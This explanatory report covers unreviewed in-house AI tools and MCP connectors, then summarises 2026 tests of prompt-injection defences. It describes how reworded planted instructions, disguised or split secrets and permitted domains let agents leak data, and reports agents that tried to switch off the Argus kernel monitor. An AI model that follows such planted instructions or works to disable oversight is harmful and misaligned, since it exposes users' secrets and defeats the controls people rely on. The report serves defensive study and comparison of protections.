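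An employee might build an internal tool and call it a trial. By the autumn, the sales managers use it every morning and she has moved to another department. Unlike a purchased product, the tool has no contract renewal date when somebody must decide whether to keep it, and it no longer has an owner. It still uses her old database account, so it will stop working if the company closes that account, and the quickest repair is to paste in somebody else's password.

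She could have asked for a review at the start, but reviewers have limited time and managers want results. Retool's *Inside the State of AI Governance* (2026), a survey of 307 heads of technology and security, found that 90% faced more pressure from the business to let staff build with AI, and 31% described near-zero tolerance for friction. The evidence that AI has overwhelmed reviewers is weaker. Since adopting AI tools, 34% of these leaders had seen code review take longer and 37% had seen it get quicker. Those figures exclude code that never reached a reviewer, such as the analyst's.

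Many companies don't check purchased products either. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's official statistics, found that only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers. An outside product can also gain access to company systems without a purchase, as Context.ai's did at Vercel when one employee granted it "Allow All" permissions. Still, if a company does have security checks, buying a product gives it a chance to apply them.

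### How often is "often"?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of in-house AI tools skip security review. That would require a full list of the tools, and the ones that skipped review are the least likely to be listed.

*The build vs. buy shift* (McKeon, 2026) gives the closest figure, from a survey of 817 people who build software tools at work. In the past year, 60% had built something outside the IT department's oversight, and 25% did so frequently. Since 64% of all respondents were senior managers or above, these were probably not mainly junior staff who didn't know the rules. The unsupervised work included data pipelines (32%) and database structures (30%), so some of it probably used company data.

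The survey comes from Retool, which sells a platform for building internal tools, and the sample includes Retool's customers. People who build tools are more likely than employees in general to have built one without permission. The question also covered tools made without AI, and a harmless script for tidying a spreadsheet would count.

In Retool's other survey, of executives, only 5% were very confident that they could see every internal tool in their company, and 43% were not confident. About 22% knew of at least one production incident in the past year caused by an AI-generated internal tool, and only 19% had monitoring that let them rule one out. Retool sells a product to executives worried about this, so it benefits from alarming results, but executives have little reason to exaggerate how poorly they know their own systems.

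In August 2026 the security company Reco published the most widely reported figure, that four in five AI tools run with no IT oversight. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*, the figure comes from anonymised data on 62 large companies, where IT or security staff had approved only 20% of the AI tools Reco observed. The figure counts tools, not people or data. If 10,000 employees use one approved assistant and four other employees have each installed a different unapproved browser extension, 80% of that company's AI tools are unapproved. The count also includes outside products, so it doesn't measure in-house tools.

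SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* (2026) reports Reco's finding that companies had authorised 79% of their online business applications, almost the reverse of the figure for AI tools. If both figures describe the same companies, those companies know how to approve software, but AI tools are not going through that process. The figures may describe different companies, however, because Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) seems to give the 79% figure for small and mid-size firms, for which it also counts 414 unapproved AI tools per 1,000 employees.

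Vanta's findings from June 2026 come from anonymised records of its software at more than 16,000 customers. A new category of alert, "AI security", went from none to hundreds a month within a year. About half of these alerts concerned virtual machines (computers simulated in software, often in a cloud service) that were running suspicious or untrusted AI models. With only hundreds of alerts across all those customers, most had none in a given month. The count started at zero because the category was new.

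Vanta also reports that 98% of unapproved suppliers never get a security review. This is almost true by definition, because unapproved suppliers haven't gone through procurement, which is what usually starts the review. More usefully, Vanta's *When tokenmaxxing leads to riskmaxxing* reports that unapproved products make up 55% of all the suppliers in use at an organisation. Together, the two figures suggest that more than half of the outside products at Vanta's customers have had no review, and that doesn't count in-house tools.

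IBM's yearly study of data breaches is the usual source for the claim that companies leave AI unprotected. IBM (2025) found that 13% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. In the latest edition, which covers breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of 602 organisations had suffered an AI-related breach. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of those lacked proper controls.

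The 97% doesn't describe companies in general, though people often quote it as if it did. Every organisation in the 2026 study had suffered some kind of breach, and the 92% applies to roughly 120 of them. Only 40% of all 602 used access controls on AI models and data, so most would have lacked them whether or not anyone attacked their AI. It is also easy to decide after a break-in that the controls were not "proper". Access controls are also different from a security review, although a review should reveal when they are missing.

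IBM also found similar incident rates for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, and concludes that how a company manages its AI matters more than where it came from. This is some evidence against the idea that building a tool is riskier than buying one. An open-source model is not the same as an in-house tool, but IBM's conclusion is plausible for both. Unapproved use seems to be a growing part of the problem. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the same study that the share of security incidents involving unapproved AI more than doubled in a year, to 43%.

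However, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. DSIT found that among British businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, only 24% had practices for managing its security risks. DSIT's sample includes very small firms and some that had not started using AI, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to. Even if a company has a review process, the analyst's tool may never go through it.

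It is therefore fair to say "often", but the evidence doesn't support a percentage. The surveys agree that people build or install a lot of software without the knowledge of those who would review it, but they don't show how much of it is dangerous.

### 17,558 flaws, then 93

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe how Trend Micro searched the code of more than 19,000 public GitHub repositories containing MCP servers to find out how many of these connectors are dangerous. That was too much code for people to read, so they started with an AI agent and then checked its findings in rounds.

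| Round | Checked by | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| **First search** | An agent running Google's Gemini | 17,558 |
| **Second look** | The same model, with instructions to be more critical | Just over 15,000 |
| **Random sample of those** | No check | 2,287 |
| **Third look** | An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 | 438 |
| **Final check** | People | 93 |

Of the 2,287 sampled reports, 93 (about 4%) identified flaws that an attacker could exploit. The first agent had flagged nearly everything that looked like a problem, despite instructions not to.

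The human reviewers rejected most of the 438 because the agent had ignored the context. For instance, it reported that an attacker could use SQL injection to change a database through a connector designed to let users change that database. In another 17% of cases, the agent reported that a server had no login, although it had been told to disregard this.

SQL injection, which let CodeWall into Lilli, was the most common type among the 93 real flaws (26%). Flaws that let an attacker run commands were second (22.5%), and flaws that gave access to files outside the intended folder were third (19%).

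Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories are vulnerable. They calculate this oddly, multiplying the number of repositories by 4.1%, the share of flaw reports that turned out to be real. Applying that share to the roughly 15,000 reports gives about 610 real flaws, in at most that many repositories, or around 3% of the total. The two estimates are close only because the number of reports happened to be close to the number of repositories. The true figure could be higher, since nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the third agent rejected. Oliveira and Fiser's own range is 600 to 1,650.

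They also suggest that AI-written code is more likely to be vulnerable. Signs of AI authorship, such as emoji in the code, appeared in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with an estimated figure of at least 20% for all repositories. But recorded activity by AI bots, their other measure, was less common in the vulnerable repositories (3%) than in all repositories (8.3%). The 68 vulnerable repositories are too few to settle the question.

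Oliveira and Fiser found a vulnerability rate of around 3%, but they deliberately didn't count a missing login as a flaw, because most MCP servers have no login. That choice is reasonable for a connector that one person runs on their own computer for their own use, but much less so once they share it with an office.

Public code is also an imperfect guide to private tools, which could be more or less risky. Many public repositories are experiments that nobody uses, and Oliveira and Fiser wondered whether MCP servers outnumbered their users. A private tool exists because somebody needed it, and it probably holds a working password to real data. It may also have had only one reader, or none if an AI wrote it, whereas strangers can read public code and report mistakes. But a private tool may sit behind a company login that makes a flaw hard to reach.

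The biggest gap is that a search of public code can't show how somebody set the tool up. Even if the analyst's connector has no flaws, her tool is risky because of her password, the two outsiders in the chat channel and the column that customers can write in. None of these would appear in the connector's repository.

### postmark-mcp: installed, not built

The analyst built her program herself, but somebody else wrote the connector she installed. An installed connector has a supplier of sorts, but because it's free, nobody raises a purchase order, and it can miss security review just as an in-house tool does.

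In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The connector, postmark-mcp, let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a service that delivers email for businesses. Its first 15 versions worked as promised. In version 1.0.16 the developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

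The attack worked without anyone tricking the model. The assistant called a tool to send an email, the tool reported that it had done so, and nothing in the exchange showed the extra recipient. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected, assuming that one in five of 1,500 weekly downloads was in active use, but admits this is a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643 and dates the altered version to 17 September. OSV's record appeared on 26 September, after about nine days of copying. The developer then deleted the package from npm, but this did not affect copies people had already installed.

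A careful reading of the code in version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong. A much simpler check, looking for the connector in Postmark's documentation or asking the company, could have shown from the start that it was an imitation. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own connector on npm. When a connector's publisher is genuine, the protection against a bad update is to stay on the version that somebody has checked.

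The analyst could have run into a similar imitation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package named mcp-server-postgres, which posed as the official connector for Postgres databases. The official package's name starts with a publisher's prefix, which is easy to leave out. The imitation ran its code during installation and sent out details of the computer, including the computer's name. That is mild for malware, and it may have been a test, but a different author could have stolen the database password during installation.

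Even a connector with no malicious code can have broad access to a computer. Reco examined 500 MCP servers from npm and found that 62% could both read files on the computer and connect to the internet. About 40% could also run commands. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 62% for all three abilities together, which doesn't match Reco's own page. Many connectors need these abilities to be useful, so the numbers don't mean that 62% are unsafe. But an employee who installs a connector to read files may not realise that it can also send them over the internet.

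### The case against heavier review

Requiring a full review of every tool would probably backfire. The World Economic Forum warns that too many controls create friction, and McKeon's survey shows that some people bypass IT because of it. Asked for the main reason they had gone around the IT department, 31% of those who had done so said they could build faster themselves, 18% said IT's process was too slow, and 10% said IT had no capacity to help. In total, 59% gave a reason related to time, and a longer review would give them more cause to avoid it.

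Most of the others said existing software didn't meet their needs or didn't connect with their other systems. A quicker review would not have solved that problem, but it might have made them more willing to submit what they built.

Banning tools has not worked well either, according to Vanta. When security teams revoke access to an unapproved tool, employees often reinstall it, which happens more than 100 times in 30 days at Vanta's average customer. Vanta, which sells a product for faster reviews, concludes that companies should speed up reviews rather than block more tools. It concedes that the pattern depends on a company's controls. Employees who can't reinstall a tool may use it on a personal laptop, where the company can't see what they do.

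Reviewing every internal tool would also take a lot of staff time. If a review takes a security engineer two days and staff build 200 small tools a year, reviewing them all takes 400 working days, which is nearly two full-time jobs. Most of that time would go on tools that couldn't do much harm. Reviewers would probably start approving tools without reading them, and the reviews would then delay the tools without protecting the company.

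### What a proportionate review would check

A review can be short if it focuses on what the tool can access. For the analyst's tool, half an hour would probably have covered the important points.

| Question | What the reviewer would find | A likely change |
|---|---|---|
| **What data can it read?** | Every customer's full record | A read-only view of cancellations, without names or phone numbers |
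| **Whose access does it use?** | The analyst's own password, saved in a file | A separate account for the tool |
| **Who can ask, and who sees the answers?** | 35 managers and two outsiders | A channel for sales staff only |
| **Can strangers' text reach it, and can it send data out?** | Customers' comments go in, and answers go to outsiders | Leave out the comments, or block messages and links to outside addresses |
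| **Who wrote the connector?** | An unknown publisher on npm | The official version, with automatic updates off |
| **Who looks after it, and until when?** | The analyst, with no end date | A named owner and a date to renew it or switch it off |

Only the fifth question involves looking at code, and a reviewer can mostly answer it from the publisher's name, so the review is feasible even when neither the reviewer nor the tool's builder can read code. The list also overlaps with the weaknesses that the US National Security Agency found in how people use MCP. According to TechInformed's summary of the agency's guidance, these include weak access controls, poor approval procedures, badly managed tokens and limited logs.

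The amount of checking should depend on the answers. An assistant that summarises public web pages and posts nothing outside the company needs little more than an entry in a register. One that reads customer records needs the half hour of checking. One that can delete records, publish or make payments should get a full review, including an attempt to break it. Vanta recommends a similar grading, based on the type of data and the importance of the system.

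None of this helps if the security team doesn't know about the tool. Vanta advises companies to trigger reviews automatically instead of relying on staff to ask. In practice, that means requiring a review before the builder can get something the tool needs. The analyst didn't need a purchase order, but she did need to connect her tool to the chat system, where an administrator can require approval for every new app. Database access is harder to control because she used a password she already had. The company would have to issue separate credentials for tools and watch for personal accounts that suddenly start running searches at all hours.

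Companies can also do some of the reviewing in advance. Koul recommends giving non-technical builders templates with secure settings already in place, and Vanta suggests keeping a library of approved ones. If the analyst had started from a template with a read-only account and a login, the reviewer would have had to check only her changes. A mistake in a template would spread to every tool made from it, so templates need a more thorough review than most of the tools do.

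A single approval also goes out of date. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. A yearly review would still miss a change made between reviews, such as the one-line change to postmark-mcp. On its first day, the analyst's tool answered her own questions from a database she was allowed to read, and a reviewer might have approved it in five minutes. That approval would not have covered the chat channel she connected it to later. A new connection should therefore prompt a new check, even if the program itself stays the same.

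## Which protections work, and how they did in tests

When an assistant reads text from strangers and can send data out, a company can rely on the model or a separate filter to recognise attacks. It can also set limits that still hold after an attacker has fooled the model. In tests published in 2026, protections that depended on recognising attacks often failed once researchers reworded the attacks. Limits held up better, but most of them made the assistant less useful or left some route open to attack.

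### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much the wording of an attack matters. They gave an agent an invented secret, told it not to send the secret anywhere except one trusted address, and asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's tool for sending data only recorded what it would have sent. They ran each task once with a clean page and once with instructions planted on the page, and counted an attack as successful only if the planted instructions made the difference.

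Ten of the attacks were worded openly, for example as a plain order to send the secret or as a fake policy notice. GPT-4o followed none of them in 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then rewrote the request to make sending the secret look like a routine technical step, or to make the attacker's address resemble the trusted one. With two of the seven rewordings, GPT-4o sent the secret in all 20 trials.

| Model | Openly worded attacks that succeeded | Reworded attacks that succeeded |
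|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 40% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 10% | 62.5% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 10% | 62.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 22% | 86.2% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 26% | 27.5% |

The right-hand column is an average over the seven rewordings and one plain version, and results varied widely among them. Two of the rewordings never worked on GPT-4o. Another worked on GPT-4o every time but never on GPT-4o mini.

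GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the other five are small models, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more useful finding is that a vendor testing only the ten openly worded attacks could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a model that leaked readily.

Small changes in wording greatly affected how often an attack worked. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one of the strongest attacks, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who picked three of the five at random would have had a 96% chance of including one that worked. But when Rahman and Kim invented 13 new disguises from scratch, none worked in 130 trials. The attack is therefore much easier for someone who already has a working example.

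Instructing the agent to protect the secret did little. When Rahman and Kim removed that instruction, the success rate of the reworded attacks on GPT-4o rose only from 32% to 38%, a smaller difference than they saw between two runs of the same test. A stricter rule that forbade sending the secret "in any form" cut the rate to zero. A version that listed the forbidden actions but left out those three words let 49% of the attacks through, so a company that relies on such a rule depends on its exact wording.

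### Warnings, filters and training

Many developers warn the model to treat outside text as information and never as instructions. In the web-page experiment by Lan and colleagues, a firm warning reduced successful attacks from 30 out of 30 to 20. Putting labels around the untrusted text made no difference.

The results were worse on a newer model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 as an agent that ran real commands on a computer. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of five runs. Without protection, GPT-5.1 resisted 2.7% of the attacks. Labels around untrusted text left that figure unchanged, and a warning raised it to 3.6%.

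A separate program that only screens incoming text can do better, because it doesn't also have to carry out the user's task. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 of the reworded pages and none of the clean ones, even though the same model often followed the instructions on those reworded pages when it was acting as the agent. Rahman and Kim treat the perfect score as an upper limit because they had told the model exactly what to look for.

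DataSentinel, a filter that Kashyap and colleagues tested on GPT-5.1, raised the share of failed attacks to only 22% and caused false alarms on 21% of harmless tasks. The researchers also cite tests in which respelled instructions got past commercial filters from Microsoft and Meta, in some cases every time, while the target model could still read them. Microsoft's classifier for Copilot also missed the EchoLeak email.

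Training the model to resist attacks has a similar weakness. SecAlign is a version of Llama that researchers trained to ignore instructions in outside text. In Rahman and Kim's test, it refused a standard injection, the kind of attack its training was designed to stop, all 20 times, while the ordinary version obeyed all 20 times. But against the reworded attacks, SecAlign leaked the secret 32.5% of the time and the ordinary version 21%. That gap is small enough to be chance, so it isn't evidence that the training did harm, but the training gave no measurable help against these attacks.

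A filter can also check outgoing messages. Rahman and Kim built one that blocked any message to an untrusted address if it contained the secret. When they had GPT-4o disguise the secret in simple ways before sending it, the filter reduced successful leaks only from 57% to 50%. An improved filter that could undo those disguises stopped all of these leaks, but it failed every time against one other disguise. An attacker therefore needs only one disguise that the filter's writer did not anticipate.

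Lan and colleagues report that two filters on outgoing data each stopped every leak, but those results are hard to interpret. The agent's attempts to send data fell from 30 out of 30 to seven with one filter and none with the other. A filter that checks a finished request shouldn't change how often the model makes one. They suggest that the model avoided suspicious requests while the second filter was active, but it had no obvious way of detecting the filter.

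Rahman and Kim also tried four of their attacks on the ChatGPT product, rather than the bare model that OpenAI offers to developers. None worked in 48 valid trials. ChatGPT might have used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions, and an outsider can't tell which. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Even so, the finished products that companies mostly buy can be safer than the models inside them.

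### Leaks that the answer does not show

Employees can't reliably detect leaks by reading the assistant's answers. In 423 of the 480 attacks that Lan and colleagues ran, the agent sent something to the attacker's server. In 95% of these successful attacks, the answer to the user looked normal.

The record of network traffic showed every leak. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server, so every contact in the experiment meant a leak. In a company, the same record would also contain thousands of legitimate requests to outside addresses, and somebody would have to know which address was the attacker's to spot a leak.

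An attacker can have the agent split a secret into pieces and send each in a separate request, so a filter that checks each request for a complete password will not find it. Lan and colleagues tested this with four pieces. The share of runs in which anything reached the attacker fell from about 99% to 77%, because the small model often made mistakes with the longer instructions. A run counted even if only one piece arrived, so the attacker got the complete secret in at most about 77% of runs.

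They also report that splitting a secret across requests cut the leakage visible in the first request by 73%. That figure is doubtful because, by their definition, a secret that shows up in the first request also counts as showing up in the first three, yet they give 26% for the first request and only 16% for the first three. Even if the figure is wrong, a monitoring system has to compare requests across a whole session to catch a split secret.

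### What developers report for newer models

Newer models differ greatly in how often they carry out planted instructions. In the tests by Kashyap and colleagues, GPT-5.1 without protection did so in 97% of the scenarios, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some developers now publish their own figures. VentureBeat reported the results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a document describing tests of a new model, for Claude Opus 4.6:

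| Setting | Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restricted coding environment** | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| **Operating a computer through its screen** | 1 | 17.8% | — |
| **Operating a computer through its screen** | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model was very safe in one job and unsafe in another, so a company that reads "0%" in a vendor's material needs to know whether the test resembles its own assistant's work. It also needs to know how many attempts the testers made. On the screen-based task, the attack success rate for a single attempt was less than a quarter of the rate for 200 attempts.

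Later models did better. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, as cited by the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026), reports that in coding tasks, attackers who adapted to the model's defences succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the outside company Gray Swan. Anthropic sells these models and chooses which results to publish, although it did publish the 78.6% figure.

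### One success in 1,000

A rate below 1% sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose that one planted message in 1,000 succeeds, and that attackers make 5,000 attempts. If each attempt is independent, meaning that its outcome has no bearing on the others, the chance that every one of them fails is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times:

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993

The attackers therefore have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and could expect about five successes. Their chance of at least one would pass 50% after 693 attempts.

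Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If one wording in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do, the average success rate is still one in 1,000, but an attacker who sends the same randomly chosen wording 5,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Trying all 1,000 wordings would guarantee success.

The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest that real attempts fall somewhere in between. If 200 attempts had each had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The measured rate of at least one success was 78.6%, so the attacks in some scenarios presumably kept failing for the same reason. The calculation is therefore more useful as a warning about low percentages than as a forecast for a particular company.

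The attacker may not need to send 5,000 messages, because a single message stored where many employees' assistants read it gets another chance to work with each question an employee asks.

### One message, several agents

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with a system of several agents. A coordinating agent received the user's question and passed parts of the work to two others, one that searched a staff database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. Privileged users could reach the private table through the system, but any other user's agent couldn't read it or find out that it existed.

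The attacker in the test had no such privileges and could not ask for the numbers directly, so they put a message containing instructions in the public table. When a privileged user asked something ordinary, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent could come across the message. If it followed the instructions, it fetched the private numbers and got the coordinating agent to have them emailed to the attacker. The limits on the database worked as designed, because the user was entitled to see the numbers.

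Naik and colleagues tried ten messages, each with and without inside knowledge of the database, in 3,000 runs per model. They calculated how many questions it took, on average, to get one complete leak.

| Model used for all three agents | Questions per successful leak |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 4 to 9 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 9 to 20 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 17 to 56 |
| **o4-mini** | 500 in one of six settings, no leaks in the others |
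| **Claude Sonnet 4** | No leaks |

The models tested date from 2025. The figures average over effective and ineffective messages, so an attacker who used only the most effective messages would have needed fewer questions. Knowing how the database was organised helped attackers only slightly. A larger database did not protect the data.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the planted instructions when it ran every agent, but not when it coordinated agents running GPT-4.1 mini. The weaker model reworded the instructions as it passed them on, and Sonnet 4 no longer detected anything suspicious. That combination leaked data once in every six to 16 questions. In a version of the system without an email agent, Sonnet 4 sometimes copied the private data into the public table when a message told it to, even when it ran every agent. A vendor's test of one model is therefore a poor guide to the safety of a system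 that combines several.

Naik and colleagues warn that if one question in 500 causes a leak, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. This implies that each person asks one question a day. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one leak in those five days is 63%, which is still far too high if the data includes social security numbers.

### Least privilege and a separate identity

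A limit on an assistant's actions works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared several such limits and some filters on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They used GPT-4o mini, an old and easily fooled model.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
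| **None** | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| **Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting)** | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| **Filter on incoming text (PIGuard)** | 0.9% | 43.3% |
| **Limits on each tool call (Progent)** | 7.2% | 63.4% |
| **Planner that never reads untrusted text (CaMeL)** | 0% | 30% |
| **Separate workers for untrusted text (AgentSys)** | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The people who built AgentSys also ran these tests, so its lead over the other protections deserves some caution. The PIGuard filter stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentSys, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks with it.

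Of the protections in the table, Progent comes closest to least privilege. It checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do, and blocks any that break them. If the task is to summarise this week's invoices, the rules can block payments, so a planted instruction to pay somebody fails even if the agent tries to follow it. Progent cut successful attacks by about three quarters with almost no loss of usefulness, but the agent used about three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

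The remaining 7.2% is not surprising, because least privilege can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to be able to read them and send replies, and an attacker can misuse both abilities by planting an instruction. At the company in OMNI-LEAK, permissions depended only on who the user was, so a privileged user's agent could fetch social security numbers even for a task that didn't need them, such as looking up a colleague's department.

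Giving the database agent its own account, with no access to the private table, could have closed that gap, because no planted message could then have made it read the numbers. But a payroll manager with a legitimate question about those numbers would have to look them up some other way. Broader access would let the agent answer the manager, but it would also reopen the gap.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many attacks are prevented by giving an assistant its own identity. The more obvious benefits come after an attack, when investigators can check the assistant's logs separately from the employee's, and an administrator can switch off the assistant's account without locking the employee out.

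### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires quickly is less useful to a thief. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) recommends that programs fetch short-lived credentials when they need them, instead of leaving passwords permanently where an agent can read them. The paper doesn't measure the benefit, but the reasoning is sound. A token that expired an hour after a programmer used it would have been useless to an assistant that found it in a file weeks later, as the one at PocketOS did.

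Short token lifetimes do nothing against misuse while the token still works. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. They also help little if the thief gets a refresh token too. They make an agent only slightly less useful for a ten-minute task, but an agent that works through the night needs a way to renew its access without waking anyone, and that renewal must also be protected.

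### Blocking the way out, or removing another part

The simplest limit on data theft is a list of addresses the assistant may contact. Software outside the model blocks messages to any other address without reading them, so rewording the attack, disguising the secret or splitting it up makes no difference.

Lan and colleagues tested a list of approved addresses 30 times. The agent tried to send data to the attacker in every run, and the list stopped it each time. Rahman and Kim also found that a list reduced leaks to unapproved addresses to zero, but they rightly say that this is true by definition, since the list blocks all such addresses. Neither test shows how often a company can write a complete list in advance, which is the harder question. An assistant that searches internal files may never need the open internet, but one that researches new suppliers has to visit addresses that nobody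 anticipated.

Attackers can also steal data through permitted addresses. Copilot's list of permitted domains failed because Microsoft's own services passed requests on to the attacker, and Claude Cowork uploaded files to Anthropic's permitted address under the attacker's account. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can use a hacked legitimate website or a redirect on a trusted site. A list of permitted addresses also doesn't prevent deletions.

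Limits on outgoing connections may stop some data leaks that filters on incoming text cannot. If somebody has tampered with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the model can leak data without a planted message, so an input filter has nothing to catch. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, found that such filters did not stop leaks from tampered models. Haryati and Zychlinski found that limits on outgoing connections also had to cover the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses.

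Preventing an assistant from sending data out removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. A company can instead remove either of the other two, which are access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. For example, it can use one assistant to read customers' complaints, without access to contracts, and another to work on contracts, without reading email from outside. This is less convenient, because nobody can ask a single question about both. It is often the cheapest protection available because it needs no new software, but it fails if an employee copies the complaints into the contracts folder to save time.

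### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Some jobs need all three parts, such as comparing a supplier's email with the company's budget and then replying. Researchers have tried to make assistants safer for these jobs by dividing the work, so that the component that reads the email does not control what the assistant does next.

In the strictest design, one model plans the work from the user's request alone and never receives untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools. CaMeL, described in 2025, works roughly like this. Planted instructions can make the second model write a misleading summary, but they can't add a step to the plan.

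The difficulty is that many plans depend on what the text contains. "Summarise this page" needs no information from the page before the agent starts. "Do whatever the client asks for in her email" can't be planned until somebody has read the email. This probably explains why estimates of CaMeL's usefulness vary so widely:

| Test | Tasks completed with a CaMeL-style design | Attacks that succeeded |
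|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and Kim (page summaries, simplified version)** | 90% | 0% |
| **Kashyap and colleagues (work through typed commands)** | 77% | 45% |
| **Wen and colleagues (AgentDojo)** | 30% | 0% |

In the first test, the component that read the page never held the secret, so it could not leak it. The 90% comes from only ten runs, on a task that was close to ideal for the design. The 45% in the second test may be due to the agent's main tool, a command line. A permitted command can do almost anything, so separating the plan from the text restricts the agent much less.

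AgentSys is an attempt to keep the separation without fixing the whole plan in advance. It works as follows:

1. The main agent decides to use a tool, such as a search of the mailbox, and states in advance what it wants back, for example a list of names and email addresses.
2. The tool's results go to a temporary worker, which is a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the user's request or the rest of the conversation.
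3. The worker picks out the requested details and returns them as structured data. The main agent never receives the original emails.
4. If the worker tries to do something with consequences, such as sending a message, another model compares that action with the user's request. This checking model doesn't see the emails either.
5. If the checking model refuses, AgentSys removes anything that looks like an instruction from the emails, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

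A planted instruction therefore disappears with the worker that read it. In an ordinary agent, it stays in the model's input and can take effect at any later step. Wen and colleagues found that in unprotected four-step tasks, instructions that arrived in the first step succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for those that arrived in the second.

With AgentSys, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30.66% to 0.78%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before, perhaps because long emails no longer cluttered its input. Most of the protection came from the separation. Without the checking model and the clean-up step, 2.19% of attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer tasks (56%). The main drawback was that the agent used about four times as many tokens, which would noticeably raise a company's bill.

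Some attacks still got through. If the main agent asks for a customer's name, the attacker can put an instruction in the name. The software that accepts the worker's reply checks that the reply is properly formatted, but not that it contains only the details the main agent asked for. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at this weakness and also had another model improve attacks automatically. The automatic method raised the success rate to 2.06% overall and to nearly 7% on the banking tasks, where a single success could cost the most.

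AgentSys also can't verify that the returned facts are true. A supplier can write a false bank account number in an invoice without using prompt injection, and a worker that extracts the number correctly will return it.

### Limits in the operating system

Kashyap and colleagues put their protection, Argus, in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another computer. However an attacker words an instruction, the agent can only steal a password file by opening it and sending its contents somewhere.

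Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project contains planted instructions to upload a cloud password. Argus would handle this in several steps:

1. It takes the programmer's request from what she typed and lists the files and addresses the request names, and what the agent may do with each. Text that the agent reads later can't add to this list.
2. Ordinary work in the project folder goes ahead without delay.
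3. When a program started by the agent opens the password file, Argus marks that program and any other program it passes data to.
4. When a marked program tries to connect to an outside address that the request didn't name, Argus pauses it before any data leaves.
5. A second model judges whether the task could need this connection. If not, Argus stops that one program. The agent sees that the command failed and can carry on with the test.

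After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session. Kashyap and colleagues tested it on four models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |

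The detailed results show that the 38.9% success rate for GPT-5.1 includes 15 attempts to switch Argus off, all of which failed. The other success rates exclude such attempts. Without them, GPT-5.1's rate would be about 44%.

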